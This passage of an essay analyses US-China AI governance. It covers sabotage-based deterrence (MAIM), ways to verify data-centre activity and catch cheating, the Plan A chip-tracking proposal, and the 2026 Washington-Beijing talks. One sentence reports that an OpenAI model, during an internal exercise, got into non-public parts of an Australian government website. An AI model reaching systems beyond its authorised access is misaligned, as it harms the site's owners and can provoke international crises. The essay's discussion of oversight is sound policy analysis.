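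Sabotage might also delay a project only briefly. A strike can destroy chips, but the victim may have copies of the weights elsewhere, and its researchers still know their methods. The United States has so much more AI compute than China that it could lose several data centers and carry on. A developer that had just made a breakthrough might have AI good enough to strengthen its computer defenses, which would leave its rival with the more violent options.

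Those options are the most dangerous part of the comparison with nuclear weapons. Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation for an attack, whereas MAIM threatens a first strike on a project that has not yet harmed anyone and may belong to a private company with millions of customers. The victim would have good reason to call the strike aggression and hit back. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the lower steps of the ladder to prevent this, and they consider physical strikes probably unnecessary.

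MAIM looks most convincing as a warning against a national project that satellites could easily spot, such as a Manhattan Project for AI in a remote desert compound. It is much less convincing against gradual automation inside several companies. Hendrycks and colleagues don't want the standoff to last for decades, and they expect the fear of sabotage to push states toward inspections. Chan and colleagues likewise urge governments to clarify whether and how they would deter a rival's automated research, while negotiating agreements and funding research on how to verify them.

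### What rivals could check

Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary halt because each side would suspect the other of working in secret. The strength of that objection depends on what states can verify. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that American, European and Chinese rules rely on developers to report on themselves, and that such reports don't replace outside checks. A government that doubts a report can send inspectors to a developer within its borders, but it can't inspect a rival's developers without the rival's consent.

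Large data centers are much easier to check than research, both at home and abroad. Research can be a few pages of code, and researchers take it with them when they change jobs. An agreement between rivals would therefore probably start with data centers.

Inspectors would have to learn what a data center was doing without learning its owner's secrets. In one method, the operator records each job as it runs, including the code, the data and regular snapshots of the model, and seals the record with a short string of characters calculated from it. If the operator changes the record later, the string won't match it. Inspectors then choose a few pieces of work at random. A computer that both sides have examined reruns them and reports only whether the results match.

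Inspectors can often detect cheating by rerunning a fairly small sample of the work. If 1% of the pieces were false and inspectors reran 300 of them, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false piece. But this method only checks jobs on declared chips, and it wouldn't by itself distinguish research agents from customer chatbots.

Whistleblowers, interviews and monitoring features built into the chips could cover some of these gaps, although China might not trust features designed by an American company. The two sides could instead add separate monitoring devices, perhaps designed together, to existing data centers. These checks have different weaknesses, so a state trying to cheat would have to defeat several at once.

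*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the University of Oxford, finds workable ways to check several kinds of agreement, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. It does so partly through computations that preserve privacy. The report offers much less hope of verifying detailed rules for AI in mobile devices, especially weapons. Drones are hard to locate, and armies don't want their enemies to examine the software inside. An agreement on self-improving research would be easier to verify, as long as the research still needs data centers.

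Even a verifiable agreement would have drawbacks. Scher and colleagues admit that under their draft treaty the United States would lose its technological lead, industry and financial markets would suffer losses, and inspections could leak sensitive information. A government that thinks it can win the race safely would see losing its lead as a reason to refuse to sign.

### Plan A

The most elaborate recent proposal for an agreement between the United States and China is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*. The group offers this detailed story about the future as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the two governments act together to delay it until 2040. The blogger hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, describes the plan as basically an arms control deal that still allows research on aligning and controlling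 AI.

The plan starts by ensuring that each government knows where nearly all the chips are, so that neither could secretly break the deal. Supporters call this arrangement "trustless". *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary of the plan, says that 98.5% of chips would operate at audited locations called "whitesites", and that the necessary verification technology would take one to two years to develop. The plan assumes that states would then have about ten years before someone could build up a significant amount of untracked computing power.

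Unlike the treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would stop AI progress at the start, Plan A lets AI advance quickly in the early 2030s under joint supervision. In the mid-2030s, the two countries pause development when models are as capable as a human genius and concentrate on alignment research. They later put millions of these systems to work. Both countries would get many of the benefits of AI during the agreement, which makes it easier to win support for than a ban, but they would also have to supervise systems that could do AI research by themselves.

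The remaining 1.5% could matter a great deal. Epoch AI estimates that the world has 20.2 million leading AI chips, and 1.5% of that is about 300,000. Roughly 13,000 H100s can perform 10^26 FLOP in three months, so if the untracked chips were about as fast as H100s, they could be enough for more than 20 runs of that size at once. They would be much more dangerous if one government held them all than if they were scattered among thousands of small owners. Inspectors would therefore need to know how many chips were missing and whether they were concentrated or scattered.

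Some critics called the plan Orwellian. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects the charge. The defense is good for the chip register, because most people will never own an advanced AI chip. The objection would be stronger if governments wanted to extend the tracking to ordinary computers.

Friedman makes a more serious criticism in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He argues that monitoring may show that a state has broken its promise, but can't give a state a reason to keep one after its leaders, its technology or the balance of power has changed. He also disputes the word "trustless", because each country would still have to trust the first declarations of compute, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes, and believe that the other side was not using inspections to spy. According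 to Friedman, many of the systems the plan needs do not yet exist, even by the plan's own assessment.

Verification can't by itself hold an agreement together, but it can give each side time to respond, which may be enough if cheating is slow. A state that expelled inspectors and seized its whitesites would reveal its intentions at once. But if its AI was already good enough to do research, the other state might have only months to respond, and would probably do so by racing or by sabotage. An agreement like Plan A therefore depends partly on the threats that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Inspectors would also make those threats more credible, because both governments would know what had happened.

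### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The real talks are much more modest. American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, under President Biden. In May 2026, at a summit in Beijing, the two governments agreed to start again. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials saw the talks as a way to learn about China's advances and weaknesses. The race model implies that such knowledge is safer if it leads to some kind of agreement.

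The first new meeting took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). President Trump was publicly rejecting limits on AI at the time (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). Days after the meeting, during President Xi's state visit to Washington, the two leaders agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents.

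The two governments described the agreement slightly differently. The White House said they had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). China's state news agency kept the usual term in *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026). Bessent later said the American agenda included checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary mentioned neither, as EconoTimes points out in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026).

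The warning channel is the most practical result so far, but as of November neither government had said publicly who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after a warning. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side might mistake a technical accident for an attack.

This could easily happen with research systems. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. Australia is an American ally, but if the website had belonged to the Chinese government, officials there might have suspected the United States of hacking it. A quick, believable explanation could prevent a crisis, especially if both countries were also preparing to sabotage each other's projects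 and half expected an attack.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent announced afterward that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. In one remark he applied this to "any military decisions", and in another only to the launch of a "major military operation". The narrower version would allow AI to launch smaller operations without human involvement. Either version would be hard to verify, for the reasons the Oxford report gives about weapons. The agreement also has no bearing on AI research, since a laboratory can automate its work without a military operation.

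BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails", a phrase that could cover almost anything. Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that their disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved.

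On November 24, 2026, Gilad Abiri's Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?") still described the next round of the dialogue as planned for that month. Abiri suggests that the two countries discuss the steps developers must take before they release a system. That would be useful, but like other rules about releases, it would not cover systems that developers use only internally.

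Chan and colleagues propose that countries share information about incidents and develop norms for reporting early signs of an intelligence explosion. The two governments could use the warning channel to report such signs, for example when a company begins to let AI run most of its research. Each would first have to collect that information at home, and neither has announced a rule for doing so. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
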